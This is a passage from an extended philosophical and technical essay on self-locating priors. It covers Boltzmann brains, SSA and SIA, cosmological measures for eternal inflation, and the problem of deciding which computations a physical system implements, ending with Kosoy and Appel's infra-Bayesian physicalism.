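Suppose universes A and B have the same law and starting state, but A also has an instruction to stop after 10^18 seconds. Encoding that number takes about 60 bits, though it may take fewer because the number is round. B needs no such instruction if it runs forever, so complexity alone favours B by up to 2^60 to 1. The counts below cover only B's first e^(10^122) seconds, because ratios in an infinite world depend on the choice of cutoff.

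This comparison assumes that a deterministic program passes through its possible states much as a random gas does. Carroll finds the assumption reasonable for parts of a universe but knows of no theorem that guarantees it. A program that fell into a short cycle might never produce a brain.

Carroll's proposal to exclude unstable theories is hard to build into a prior over worlds described without observers. It would require finding the observers in each world and comparing their memories with that world's history. No general method can determine whether a given program will ever produce a brain.

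The counting rules give different answers about both the world and your place in it. For a rough comparison, suppose your present experience contains a million bits of information, Boltzmann brains have every million-bit experience equally often, and exactly one ordinary observer in each universe has your experience.

| Rule | Odds between A and B | Who you are if B is real |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity alone | 2^60 to 1 for B | No answer |
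| SSA, all observers in the class | over 2^999,500 to 1 for A | Boltzmann brain |
| SSA, only your duplicates in the class | 2^60 to 1 for B | Boltzmann brain |
| SIA | about e^(10^122) to 1 for B | Boltzmann brain |
| Pointers, if ordinary observers have short ones | about 2^60 to 1 for B | Ordinary observer |

If the reference class includes all observers, SSA gives Elga's result, and Elga notes that his model assumes a rule of this kind. At least one in 10^124 observers in A has your experience, compared with about one in 2^1,000,000 in B. The result depends on counting Boltzmann brains with meaningless experiences as observers you could have been. If the class contains only your duplicates, this evidence against B disappears. Carroll prefers this narrower comparison, so he needs cognitive instability to reject B.

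SIA multiplies B's weight by the number of your duplicates there, and dividing e^(10^122) by 2^1,000,000 barely changes it. Azhar and colleagues try to avoid this result by weighting universes by their number of observers within a single theory but not between theories. That distinction is hard to maintain with a prior over programs, because the Solomonoff prior can be read as a single theory in which coin flips choose the world, and their rule becomes SIA when applied to that theory.

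If both universes halt, a penalty for computing time reverses SIA's result. B gains at most about one Boltzmann brain for every e^(10^66) steps, so dividing B's weight by its running time removes far more weight than the extra observers add. But the penalty also makes a long future almost impossible to believe in, whatever the evidence.

### Which observers are cheap to locate

The most comfortable answer is to give observers less weight the longer the pointer needed to locate them, since this allows a long future and still makes your memories trustworthy. By Hutter's figures, about 340 bits can locate one brain-sized region at one moment in the history of the visible universe. Most moments around e^(10^66) years from now take about 1.4 × 10^66 bits to specify.

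A pointer could instead give a brain's position in an ordered list of Boltzmann brains. The first brain with your experience would come at around position 2^1,000,000, which takes about a million bits to write down, so the pointer is no shorter than a transcript of the experience. Including later duplicates adds little weight if the weights fall smoothly along the list, because the weights of all positions sum to at most one.

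Srednicki and Hartle's xerographic distribution can also put all the weight on ordinary observers. Carroll considers that cheating, because no observer can check whether they belong to the favoured group. Weighting observers by pointer length would favour the same group without referring to whose memories are true. But the argument works only if the law, a location and a translation into data together describe your experience in fewer than a million bits. This condition is close to Finney's unproved conjecture about short programs. The pointer also has to specify any random events that you remember. A short program that picked out only Boltzmann brains with coherent memories would make the list much shorter, so each position on it would take fewer bits to specify.

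SSA and SIA also imply pointer lengths. SSA with all observers in the reference class gives everyone in a world a pointer of the same length. By Kraft's inequality, equal-length pointers to e^(10^122) observers must each have at least 1.4 × 10^122 bits, so an ordinary observer in B needs a pointer as long as any Boltzmann brain's. SIA requires pointers of the same length in both universes, so an observer in A also needs 1.4 × 10^122 bits, although 412 bits would be enough to number everyone there. Nobody has derived either of these requirements from a description of the worlds, or proved that ordinary observers have the short pointers that would make their memories trustworthy.

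## Ratios of observers in infinite worlds

A universe that never ends can contain infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains. Applying SSA requires the share of all observers who are ordinary, but infinity divided by infinity has no definite value. The usual remedy is to count observers in some order and take the limit of the running share, but the result depends on the order.

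Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, imagine an infinite road with a wall across it. Houses are 100 metres apart west of the wall and 10 kilometres apart east of it. If you count outwards from the wall by distance, you pass 100 western houses for each eastern one, so the western share tends to 100/101. If you alternate between western and eastern houses, it tends to 1/2. Both methods eventually reach every house, and both are natural, whereas reordering the whole numbers to change the share of even ones looks like a trick.

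### Eternal inflation

Physicists face this problem because of inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion that most cosmologists think came before the hot big bang. Inflation stops in a region when the high-energy state of space that drives it decays. In the time it takes distances to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), an inflating region grows into about 20 regions of the original size. *Eternal inflation and its implications* points out that if more than one in 20 of these keeps inflating, the inflating volume grows and inflation never ends. Regions that stop inflating become "pocket universes", and ours would be one of them.

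In an eternally inflating universe, everything that physics allows happens infinitely many times. In *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end*, Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010) ask on what grounds we could still call winning the lottery unlikely if infinitely many people win and infinitely many lose.

A simplified model shows how much the order of counting matters. At each step, one third of every inflating region becomes a pocket universe, and each of the other two thirds expands to the size of the original region. The number of new pockets therefore doubles at each step. Suppose each pocket produces one early observer immediately and ten late observers ten steps later. If you follow a single pocket through its history, one observer in 11 is early. If you instead count everyone in the multiverse up to some step, only about one pocket in 1,024 is old enough to have late observers,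 so early observers outnumber late ones by about 102 to 1, however late the cutoff is.

### Three cutoffs

A rule for getting finite ratios out of such a world is called a measure. Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, describe the recipe for measures that use a clock:

1. Choose a finite patch of inflating space and set the clock to zero there.
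2. Follow freely falling paths from every point of the patch into the future.
3. End each path when its clock reaches a chosen time, and count the events of types A and B in the region covered.
4. Let the chosen time grow, and take the limit of the ratio of A to B.

They expect the limit not to depend on the starting patch. It can depend very strongly on the choice of clock.

The simplest clock measures proper time, the time an ordinary watch on the path would show. According to *Eternal inflation and its implications*, the number of pocket universes then grows by a factor of about exp(10^37) every second. At any cutoff, nearly all pockets have only just formed, so young observers vastly outnumber older ones, a result called the "youngness paradox". Under this measure, almost certainly no civilisation in our universe is even one second more advanced than ours, because such a civilisation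 would need a slightly older pocket.

In *Making predictions in the multiverse*, Freivogel (2011) calculates that, under the proper time measure, observers 13 billion years after their big bang would outnumber those at 13.7 billion years by a factor of exp(10^60), assuming even faster inflation. The most common observers would be "Boltzmann babies", which fluctuate into existence while their pocket universe is still far too hot for life. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) concludes that our observations rule out this measure.

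The scale factor cutoff uses a clock that advances by one unit whenever the space around it stretches by a factor of e. Regions that inflate faster get no extra weight, because every expanding region grows by the same factor per unit. A bias towards youth remains, but our region takes roughly 14 billion years per unit, so an observer who is a million years younger gets only about 0.02% more weight. *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure* (2008) finds that the measure also predicts an energy of empty space that agrees well with the observed value.

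The main weakness of scale factor time is that the clock nearly stops inside galaxies, which no longer expand, and would run backwards in a collapsing region. De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008), in *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse*, describe several ways to adjust the clock, which generally lead to different predictions. *4-volume cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2019) proposes a clock based on four-dimensional volume to avoid the problem with collapsing regions. *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* (2010) considers a family of clocks that includes scale factor time. Clocks on one side of scale factor time suffer from the youngness paradox, while those on the other side imply that most observers live in cold empty space.

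The causal patch cutoff counts only events that could send a signal to the end of one freely falling path, and it uses no global clock. The idea comes from the study of black holes, where physicists get contradictions if they describe the inside and the outside together, although no single observer could see both. The cutoff also predicts the energy of empty space fairly well. If that energy were much larger, expansion would have carried most matter out of the patch before observers evolved.

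However, the result depends on where the path starts. Some paths enter regions where empty space has zero energy, and these paths never end. Their patches can have infinite volume, so the measure needs an added rule to exclude them. *Predictions from Star Formation in the Multiverse* (2009) suggests that the measure may be valid only where the energy of empty space is positive. Freivogel adds that both the patch and the scale factor cutoff tend to predict that we should observe a negative value for this energy, which we don't.

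The surviving measures are closely related, although their definitions differ. The causal patch gives the same probabilities as a global cutoff called light-cone time if its path starts in the longest-lived kind of inflating space. The scale factor cutoff is approximately equivalent to counting events within a fixed distance of such a path.

### Which cutoffs leave Boltzmann brains in the majority

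According to Freivogel, Boltzmann brains dominate under both of these surviving measures if even one kind of empty space decays more slowly than it produces brains. By Carroll's estimate of the waiting time for a brain, our kind would have to decay within about e^(10^66) years to avoid this. Freivogel knows of no kind that decays too slowly, but string theory may allow 10^1000 kinds.

The causal patch does worse with some starting probabilities. *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* reports a severe excess of Boltzmann brains in the closely related causal diamond when the starting probabilities come from the Hartle–Hawking wave function, a proposal for the initial state of the universe.

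Brains also seem to outnumber ordinary observers under the "pocket-based" measure, which assigns a weight to each kind of pocket and then counts observers inside it. A finite piece of a pocket produces only finitely many ordinary observers, while brains keep forming there forever. De Simone and colleagues describe another measure, the "stationary" one, that avoids both brains and the youngness paradox. But it seems to predict that we should find an extreme value for the strength of gravity, and the actual value is well inside the range that allows life.

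### Does time end at the cutoff?

Bousso and colleagues conclude from these cutoffs that time can end. Suppose everybody looks at a watch at one o'clock and again at two. At any cutoff, some people have seen one o'clock but not yet two. Because the population grows exponentially, their share doesn't shrink as the cutoff moves later. If probabilities are ratios of counted events, a person who sees one o'clock therefore has some chance of never seeing two.

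Under the scale factor cutoff, the share of people who get through t more units of expansion is about e^(−3t), which falls to one half after 0.23 units, or a little over three billion years at 14 billion years per unit. Bousso and colleagues calculate a 50% chance that time will end within 3.3 billion years under this cutoff and within 3.7 billion years under the causal patch. Under the proper time cutoff, time would almost certainly end within the next second.

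Guth and Vanchurin devised a puzzle that makes the conclusion harder to dismiss. A fair coin decides which of two people takes a one-minute nap and which sleeps for an hour. Suppose the multiverse grows ninefold in the 59 minutes between the two alarms. Then nine times as many short naps as long ones finish before any cutoff, so someone who wakes up should be 90% sure that they had the short nap. If both people go back to sleep and wake together just after the hour, the probability returns to 50%. Bousso and colleagues can explain the change because, in their view, some long sleepers reach the end of time before their alarm rings, which makes waking up evidence of a short nap.

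Guth and Vanchurin reply that the cutoff is only a way to take a limit. Every whole number can be doubled, even though doubling the larger half of the numbers up to N gives results above N. In their view, the laws of physics generate the multiverse step by step, as a rule generates the whole numbers, and nothing in those laws makes the process stop. They accept the 90% as a peculiar bias towards experiments that report early. Bousso and colleagues answer that without the cutoff there is no set of observers in which the ratios are defined.

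Guth and Vanchurin's account seems better for a prior over worlds. A program can specify an endless history without mentioning a cutoff, so the cutoff is part of the link between the world and the evidence and can't destroy anything in the world. But then the shift from 50% to 90% and back changes the probability without any new information, which is a good reason to distrust the measure.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

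Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, calls the problem unsolved, and *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) criticizes the usual cutoffs because their predictions vary widely. Physicists still use them. *Axiverse Lampposts* (2026), for instance, estimates the number of observers by counting the protons and neutrons in one causal diamond. Azhar and colleagues set the problem aside, so for now their indifference principle applies only to very large but finite universes.

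Nomura and Ugajin (2026), in *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity*, obtain probabilities without a geometric cutoff. Recent calculations suggest that a closed universe has essentially only one possible quantum state. Nomura and Ugajin condition this state on what an observer has measured so far and calculate the relative probabilities of the possible next results. Whether the method works for a realistic cosmology depends on unconfirmed assumptions about quantum gravity.

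Eternal inflation might also not happen. *Breaking Eternal Inflation* (2025) argues that the standard derivation mistakenly treats quantum uncertainty as real random fluctuations. But it also considers theories in which quantum states collapse spontaneously, which contain real fluctuations, so the problem of observer ratios can return.

### A measure as part of the prior

Dorr and Arntzenius think a measure describes a reasoner's prior about its own location in the world. Tegmark has written that there is a correct measure which nature "subscribes to", but Dorr and Arntzenius see no reason to believe in such a fact beyond the ordinary physical facts about fields and spacetime. They think physicists who search for the correct measure are looking for the wrong kind of thing.

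They recommend a weighted average of simple measures. For a fully specified world w, the prior probability of having some property F is

$$C(\text{I am }F\mid w)=\sum_i a_i\,\mu_i(F)$$

where μ_i(F) is the share that the i-th measure gives to F in w, and the weights a_i add up to one and are generally larger for simpler measures. On the infinite road, equal weights for the two ways of counting give a probability of about 75% of living in the west. Dorr and Arntzenius find the answer of 100/101 somewhat dogmatic, and they doubt that any plausible general principle supports 1/2.

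A world without a pointer does not by itself determine the likelihood of the reasoner's evidence, but the formula does if F is that evidence. The formula also limits how much one bad measure counts against a world. Suppose the proper time measure has half the weight and gives our evidence practically no probability, while another measure has the other half and gives it one in a million. The likelihood is then one in two million, so the failure of proper time reduces the world's weight only by a factor of two. The physicist Paul Steinhardt has argued that inflation predicts nothing if it needs an added measure. Dorr and Arntzenius reply that our evidence counts heavily against a world only if every simple measure makes that evidence extremely improbable, and nobody has shown this for eternal inflation.

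In a world with infinitely many observers, it is contradictory to require that probabilities stay the same under every one-to-one rearrangement of the observers. A critic might require this on the grounds that no order of counting deserves special treatment. But if black and white houses alternate like squares on an infinite chessboard, one rearrangement makes every third house black, another makes every fifth black, and so on. The probability of living in a black house would have to equal all of these shares at once. Dorr and Arntzenius conclude that the requirement would force us to be certain that the number of observers is finite, and they reject it.

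Dorr and Arntzenius's own proposal depends on what counts as simple. They prefer measures that use the distances that matter in physics over those that use artificial ones. This is less circular than choosing a universal machine by looking at physics, because each measure applies within a given world and can use that world's distances. But the weights still depend on a description language. Dorr and Arntzenius also acknowledge that simplicity alone would admit measures that count rocks as observers.

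*Against Self-Location* (2024) raises the more basic objection that rationality requires neither indifference nor the other popular rules for self-location. It draws on Bertrand's paradox, in which several natural ways of choosing a line "at random" across a circle give different probabilities. Averaging makes the choice less extreme but does not determine the weights, so two people could agree on the prior weight of every world and still disagree about which worlds the evidence supports.

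### Pointers in an infinite world

Weighting observers by pointer length requires no cutoff, because the weights are positive and have a finite sum, so the order in which they are added doesn't matter. On the infinite road, a pointer could use one bit to pick the side of the wall and the earlier code for room numbers to pick the house. Each side would then get half the weight.

Limits of running shares, by contrast, give every individual house a probability of zero. Dorr and Arntzenius allow this by not requiring probabilities to add up over infinite collections. But if you learned that you lived in the first house west of the wall, either way of counting would give that fact zero probability on the infinite road, so you would have to reject the infinite road in favour of any finite road with such a house. Pointers give that house a probability of 1/4, but they also give the two houses next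 to the wall half the total weight, although infinitely many people live further out.

Pointers could also remove the youngness paradox. In the model where the number of pockets doubles, a pointer can specify the step, then a pocket formed at that step, and then an observer inside it. The balance between early and late observers then depends only on the codes used inside each pocket, not on how many new pockets form.

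*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that observers with a universal prior will consider themselves ordinary even if they know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains. It concludes that the number of Boltzmann brains is no reason to reject a cosmological model. If so, one of the main tests physicists apply to measures no longer gives a reason to reject them. The argument again depends on ordinary observers having shorter descriptions than Boltzmann brains.

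Favouring some locations also causes problems. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, find that this is an attractive answer to scepticism but leads to puzzles about known chances and about reflection, the principle that your confidence now should match the confidence you expect to have later. Pointers easily produce such a puzzle. Suppose two people are in identical rooms that are equally easy to locate, and a fair coin decides which room will have a huge statue outside its door. If the statue makes the pointer to that room three bits shorter, the person inside gets eight times the weight of the other. Before the toss, each person should be 50% confident that the statue will be outside their own door. Once the statue is in place, the weighting implies that each should be 89% confident that it is outside their door, even though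 neither has looked.

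## Deciding which computations a physical world runs

Pointers, cutoffs and counting rules all assume that we can recognise an observer in a physical description of a world. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a world contains you if it runs your program. But laptops and brains are described in physics as particles and fields, not programs. The theory therefore needs a rule for deciding whether a given physical world runs a given program. Philosophers call this relation between a world and a program "implementation".

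### The mapping account

*Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak, 2012) describes the usual starting point. A physical system implements a program if some mapping labels its physical states with the program's states so that the physical changes follow the program's rules. If the rules lead from state S to state T, any physical state labelled S must lead to one labelled T. For a laptop, the mapping labels some voltage ranges 0 and others 1.

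This account suits a prior over objective worlds because whether a mapping exists doesn't depend on anyone having thought of it, but far too many mappings exist.

### Putnam's rock

A finite automaton is a machine with a finite list of states and rules for moving between them. If it is "inputless", its current state alone determines the next one. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every inputless finite automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock. With four physical states, the argument goes like this:

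1. Watch a rock for four minutes. Gravity and radiation from outside keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice.
2. Let r₁ be the set of all exact states that the rock passes through in the first minute, r₂ the set for the second minute, and so on. No exact state is in two of these sets.
3. Work out four steps of the automaton on paper and write its states next to r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄.
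4. If an automaton state appears more than once, map all the physical states next to it to that state.

The table does this for three automata. The "blinker" alternates between A and B. The "stopper" has the rules C→D, D→E, E→E and F→D, and never reaches F if it starts in C. The "counter" counts from 0 to 3 in binary and then starts again.

| Minute | Rock | Blinker | Stopper | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
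| 1 | r₁ | A | C | 00 |
| 2 | r₂ | B | D | 01 |
| 3 | r₃ | A | E | 10 |
| 4 | r₄ | B | E | 11 |

For the blinker, A means "r₁ or r₃" and B means "r₂ or r₄". The rock goes from A to B and back, as the blinker's rules require, so it implements the blinker. By the same method, it also implements the stopper and the counter during the same four minutes. We can map a longer run onto the rock by dividing the time into shorter intervals.

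Sprevak points out that many legitimate physical states group together very different arrangements of matter, as "r₁ or r₃" does. For instance, a rock can have the same thermal energy in an enormous number of ways. This weakens the reply that "r₁ or r₃" isn't a real physical state. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, also declines to rely on that reply, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

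The philosopher John Searle gave a less formal argument about a brick wall, which contains more than 10^25 moving atoms. He claimed that with so much activity, some pattern in the wall must have the same structure as the word processor WordStar. He concluded that observers assign computations to physical systems, and that computations are not part of the physics. Searle didn't show how to find the pattern, whereas Putnam's method constructs one for any inputless automaton. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, traces the idea to an earlier suggestion by Ian Hinckfuss, made in the 1970s, that a bucket of water in the sun could implement the organisation of a human mind.

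### If every rock runs every program

These arguments are usually raised against computational theories of the mind, because they seem to show that such theories imply rocks have minds. They are an equally serious problem for a prior that finds reasoners by the programs they run, even if running a program has nothing to do with consciousness.

Suppose a reasoner receives four camera frames, each black or white. An automaton with no inputs can imitate the reasoner together with any fixed series of frames, because the frames can be built in. There are 16 possible series, half of which end with a black frame and half with a white one. Under Putnam's method, every rock implements the automata for all 16.

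If each of these counts as an observer, we can no longer use the evidence to distinguish between worlds. Under SSA, a black last frame has a likelihood of one half whatever the laws of physics are. SIA favours worlds with more rocks and more time, regardless of what the camera shows. Checking only whether the evidence occurs somewhere fails too, since a single rock contains all 16 series.

### What the rock would have done

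Chalmers replies that a mapping must also be right about what would have happened in other circumstances. A system in a state labelled A must go to a state labelled B however it came to be in A. Putnam's mapping doesn't guarantee this. If an extra photon had hit the rock in the second minute, the rock might have entered a state with no label. The mapping also leaves out the stopper's rule F→D, because no state of the rock is labelled F.

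Chalmers then shows that a slightly better rock passes this test. It needs a "clock", which reliably goes through a series of states, and a "dial", which stays wherever someone sets it. A wristwatch and a scratch on the surface would be enough. Write [i, j] for clock reading i with the dial at j. For the stopper, the labels are:

- With the dial at 1, [1,1] is C, [2,1] is D, and all later readings are E.
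- With the dial at 2, [1,2] is F, [2,2] is D, and all later readings are E.

All four rules now hold, including F→D, and they would hold for either setting of the dial. Chalmers proves that any system with a clock and a dial implements every inputless automaton, provided the clock never runs out of readings.

He concludes that inputless automata are too simple to describe a mind, because each follows a fixed path from its starting state. The path of an automaton with inputs can vary with those inputs, and a system implements it only if it would also respond correctly to inputs it never receives. The rock with the watch fails this test because it would do the same thing whatever its input.

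A weaker form of the problem remains. One program might print 0 for every input, while another checks whether each input is prime and then prints 0 anyway. If a machine running the first program also has a dial and a complete record of past inputs, each possible record corresponds to one state of the prime checker, so a mapping can label it with that state. The machine then implements the prime checker without testing whether any number is prime. Similarly, anything that behaves exactly like you and keeps such a record would count as running your program, even a giant table of prepared answers. This is a much smaller problem for a prior than Putnam's rock, since very few objects behave like you.

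Some philosophers doubt that unrealised possibilities should matter. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues that over a finite period every open system goes through the same series of states as a program running on a given input. Chalmers discusses a related worry from Tim Maudlin. Blocking a connection in an inactive part of a brain changes some facts about what the brain would have done, but it seems implausible that this changes the person's experience. Bostrom's example of insulated wires raised the same difficulty for counting minds.

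The requirement also affects what a world hypothesis has to contain. A complete history lists what the rock did, but not what it would have done if another photon had hit it. Suppose one program computes a history from a law and another prints the same history from a stored list. The histories are identical, but only the first program supplies a law from which we could work out what the rock would have done. To apply Chalmers's test with a prior over printed histories, like Schmidhuber's, we would first need to add laws to its hypotheses.

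### States with parts

Chalmers's main proposal is to describe programs as "combinatorial state automata", whose states have separate parts. Each part must correspond to its own region of the physical system, and the program's rules must hold for every combination of the parts' states.

The counter in the table has two parts, a left bit and a right bit. The right bit flips at every step, and the left bit flips only if the right bit is 1. Suppose the left half of the rock passes through states l₁ to l₄ while the right half passes through m₁ to m₄. For the left bit, a mapping can label l₁ and l₂ as 0 and l₃ and l₄ as 1. For the right bit, it can label m₁ and m₃ as 0 and m₂ and m₄ as 1. This gives the correct run of 00, 01, 10, 11.

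The combination of l₁ and m₂ has the labels 0 and 1, so the left bit should change to 1 at the next step. But if the left half continues along its usual path, it goes to l₂, which is also labeled 0. The rock fails to run the counter because its halves don't affect each other the way the counter's bits do.

Without the separate regions, "the left bit is 0" could mean "the whole rock is in r₁ or r₂", and Putnam's trick would work again. Chalmers admits that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since ordinary computers move data from place to place in memory.

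Chalmers also found a system that passes the test without seeming to run the program. Each of its parts stores a copy of what all the parts contained one step earlier, so no two histories lead to the same state and a mapping can label every state correctly. With three parts, the stored strings triple in length at each step. After 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start, so he is confident that no realistic system works like this.

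That answer is adequate for questions about brains and rocks. But a prior over all computable worlds also includes worlds with other physics, and some of these are very simple. For example, a program that repeatedly joins three strings and copies the result is only a few lines long. Under Chalmers's definition, such simple worlds would implement an enormous range of programs. Chalmers suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each rule, but leaves the details open.

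Sprevak argues that the account doesn't block the triviality arguments and also loses information about how programs work. A Turing machine has a head that follows rules and a tape that holds data. A combinatorial automaton puts both in one long list of parts, so a system could implement the list without having anything like a separate head and tape. Whether a world runs a given program may then depend on which kind of abstract machine we use to describe the program.

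Even a strict test for which computations a world runs wouldn't determine how many observers it contains. Chalmers accepts that one computer could run two complex programs at once and have two minds. Shagrir considers systems that implement several complex automata simultaneously, and each automaton could count as a separate observer under SIA.

### Interventions

Recent work on neural networks provides a more exact way to test causal structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the physical system and the program as sets of variables that affect one another. An experimenter can intervene by forcing some variables to take chosen values. The two systems match if

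$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i))=\text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

where L is the physical system, H is the program, i is an intervention on L, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on H, and τ translates physical states into program states. So intervening on the physical system and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the program.

Their definition also lets us recode the physical variables first. This is useful for neural networks, which often spread one piece of information over many units. In one example, a network determines whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, such as both matching or neither matching. Researchers couldn't find the steps of a simple program for this task in separate groups of units, but they could after rotating the coordinates that describe the units' activity.

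If every recoding is allowed, the old problem comes back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any neural network matches any algorithm for the task it performs, assuming, among other things, that the network gives the right outputs, preserves all information about its inputs, and is big enough for the algorithm's steps to fit. The theorem is close to Putnam's result for automata with inputs, that the right behaviour guarantees every possible internal structure, but here the match passes a much more demanding test.

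Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible recodings on untrained networks with random settings. With these recodings, small networks matched the expected results of interventions more than 80% of the time. Untrained language models matched almost perfectly on a task of working out who receives something in a sentence, although they couldn't do the task themselves. The recodings had evidently supplied much of the structure. As one of the language models learned the task, simpler recodings began to work, which suggests that the complexity of the recoding measures something about the network.

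Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in all these cases, because the mapping shows how to control it. They consider an unnatural mapping a poor explanation because it is unlikely to predict what the network will do with new inputs. A scientist can choose an explanation that suits their purpose, but a prior has to specify which programs run in a world before anyone in that world has a purpose. Kosoy and Appel's test also involves counterfactuals, but it varies the program's output instead of the state of the matter.

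### Mechanisms and information

Mechanistic accounts require a computing system to have parts whose function is to carry out the computation. The rock fails this requirement because none of its parts has the function of blinking or counting. Gualtiero Piccinini developed the best-known mechanistic account, and according to *Review of Physical Computation*, he rejects the view that every physical system performs every computation. In *Against computational perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo argues that such functions don't depend on anyone's perspective.

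A prior would need a definition of "function" that works in every world. If functions come only from natural selection or design, a Boltzmann brain has none and runs no program, even if it is identical to your brain atom for atom. This would conveniently remove Boltzmann brains from the count, but it would make your program's existence depend on events long before it started running.

In their 2024 book *The Physical Signature of Computation*, Anderson and Piccinini return to mappings and add a condition from information theory. A physical state must carry exactly as much information about the unfolding computation as the program state it maps onto. The stopper in the table seems to fail this condition. Its states r₃ and r₄ are both labelled E, but r₃ also reveals that the previous state was D, while r₄ reveals that it was E. A machine that records all its inputs would fail to implement the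 prime checker for the same reason, since its records contain more information than the checker's states do.

The condition handles these examples well, but it can't apply to exact microscopic states if the laws of physics are reversible. The exact state of an isolated computer then determines its entire past, so that state carries too much information for almost any program. The condition therefore has to apply to coarser states, and somebody has to choose which differences between exact states to ignore.

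Philosophers were still arguing in 2026 about the choice of variables and boundaries. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) grants that any scientific account must make this choice, but denies that this makes computation a matter of how we label things. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) adds that Putnam's mappings between a rock and a program fail because nothing in the rock responds lawfully to the interventions that the program allows. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues instead that computation depends on an observer, even in mechanistic accounts, because it requires a choice of states, boundaries and mapping. A prior can avoid relying on an observer by using a rule that fixes these choices in advance, but the rule must cover every possible physics, including worlds without anything like atoms or regions of space.

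### Charging for the mapping

Somebody had to run the blinker on paper before filling in its column in the table. If the automaton were searching for the millionth prime, that person would have found the prime before looking at the rock. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued that when the mapping does all the computation in this way, we have no reason to say that the rock computes anything. A pocket calculator is different because one short rule for reading its display works for every sum, including sums nobody has done before. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* also rejects these arguments on grounds of computational complexity.

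One way to turn this into a rule is to limit the length of the mapping, but this doesn't necessarily exclude the rock, because the mapping can be a short program. The program reads a clock, runs the automaton for that many steps and uses the result as the label, so it is only slightly longer than the automaton's own program. A list of labels would be much longer, taking ten trillion bits for a trillion steps of an automaton with 1,024 states.

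Limiting the mapping's length works even less well when we ask whether a world runs a program we already have, such as your source code. A mapping from a rock can then refer to the code instead of containing it, so it needs only a clock reading and a few instructions. Finding the same program in a brain requires a description of how neurons store and process information, which is probably much longer. A limit on length alone could therefore imply that the rock runs the program and the brain doesn't.

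Limiting the mapping's running time would also help. If a mapping takes a million steps to label the state after a million steps of the program, it is probably running the program itself. But reading a real brain also takes a lot of computation, so the boundary between translating and simulating is as unclear as it was for pointers. The encrypted simulation in Rice's example shows why the limit should apply to the best possible mapping, whether or not anyone knows it. Reading the result is quick with the key, but without it, reading the result could take far longer than running the simulation again.

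A penalty for length also gives little weight to some computations that seem genuine. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* points out that application programs run on top of programming languages, which run on machine code, which runs on logic gates. A mapping from physics to the application has to describe every layer, so each one makes the description longer. If an emulator takes another 10,000 bits to describe, a copy of you running inside it has its weight divided by 2^10,000, even though it runs the same program as you. The author suspects there is a simple definition of implementation that would remove this penalty, but considers finding it an unsolved problem and allows that the definition might be uncomputable.

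The length of a mapping also depends on the choice of universal machine. Suppose that a mapping counts only if it has at most 1,000 bits, and that changing machines can alter its length by 300 bits. A mapping that takes 900 bits on one machine would qualify, but it could take 1,200 bits on another and fail. The choice of machine would therefore affect both a world's weight and whether you exist in it. Penalizing longer mappings gradually would avoid the sharp cutoff, but the results would still depend on the machine.

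In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel (2024) argues that even if every system computes everything, claims about computation need not be empty. Once the context picks out a particular way of regarding a system, whether the system runs a given program is a substantive question. A laptop's designers and users provide that context, but a world described without observers has nobody to provide it, so the prior itself has to include a way of regarding matter as computation.

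## How infra-Bayesian physicalism derives which computations are realised

Kosoy and Appel include the link between matter and computation in each hypothesis by specifying how the physics depends on the outputs of programs. An operation called the bridge transform then derives which programs the world runs, or "realises".

For example, suppose program P calculates the quintillionth decimal digit of pi and prints 0 if the digit is even and 1 if it is odd. Arithmetic determines the output, but a reasoner that hasn't done the calculation doesn't know it.

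### Uncertainty without weights

An ordinary Bayesian might give each output of P a probability of 1/2. Kosoy and Appel instead use Knightian uncertainty, represented by a set of probability distributions with no weights assigned to them. The set is convex, so it contains every mixture of its members. Complete uncertainty about P is the set of all distributions over its two outputs, from "certainly 0" to "certainly 1". An agent with such a belief finds each policy's highest expected loss across the distributions in the set, then picks the policy for which that loss is lowest.

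Averaging over the set would give a single distribution again. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy illustrates the problem with a single distribution using a stream of bits in which the reasoner understands only every second bit. Suppose the even-numbered bits are fair coin flips, and two thirds of the odd-numbered bits are 0s. Hypothesis A treats every bit as a fair coin. Hypothesis B has the right odds for the odd-numbered bits but expects 60% of the even-numbered ones to be 1s. Each pair of bits favours B by about 0.05 bits of evidence on average, so after a thousand pairs the evidence favours B by about 2^52 to 1, and the reasoner is confidently wrong about the bits it used to understand. A set-valued version of A can keep the even-numbered bits fair and include every possible distribution for the odd-numbered ones. If the true distribution is anywhere in the set, the agent's expected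 loss is no higher than the worst case it planned for. A set-valued hypothesis therefore suits a reasoner that is too small to describe its whole world in detail.

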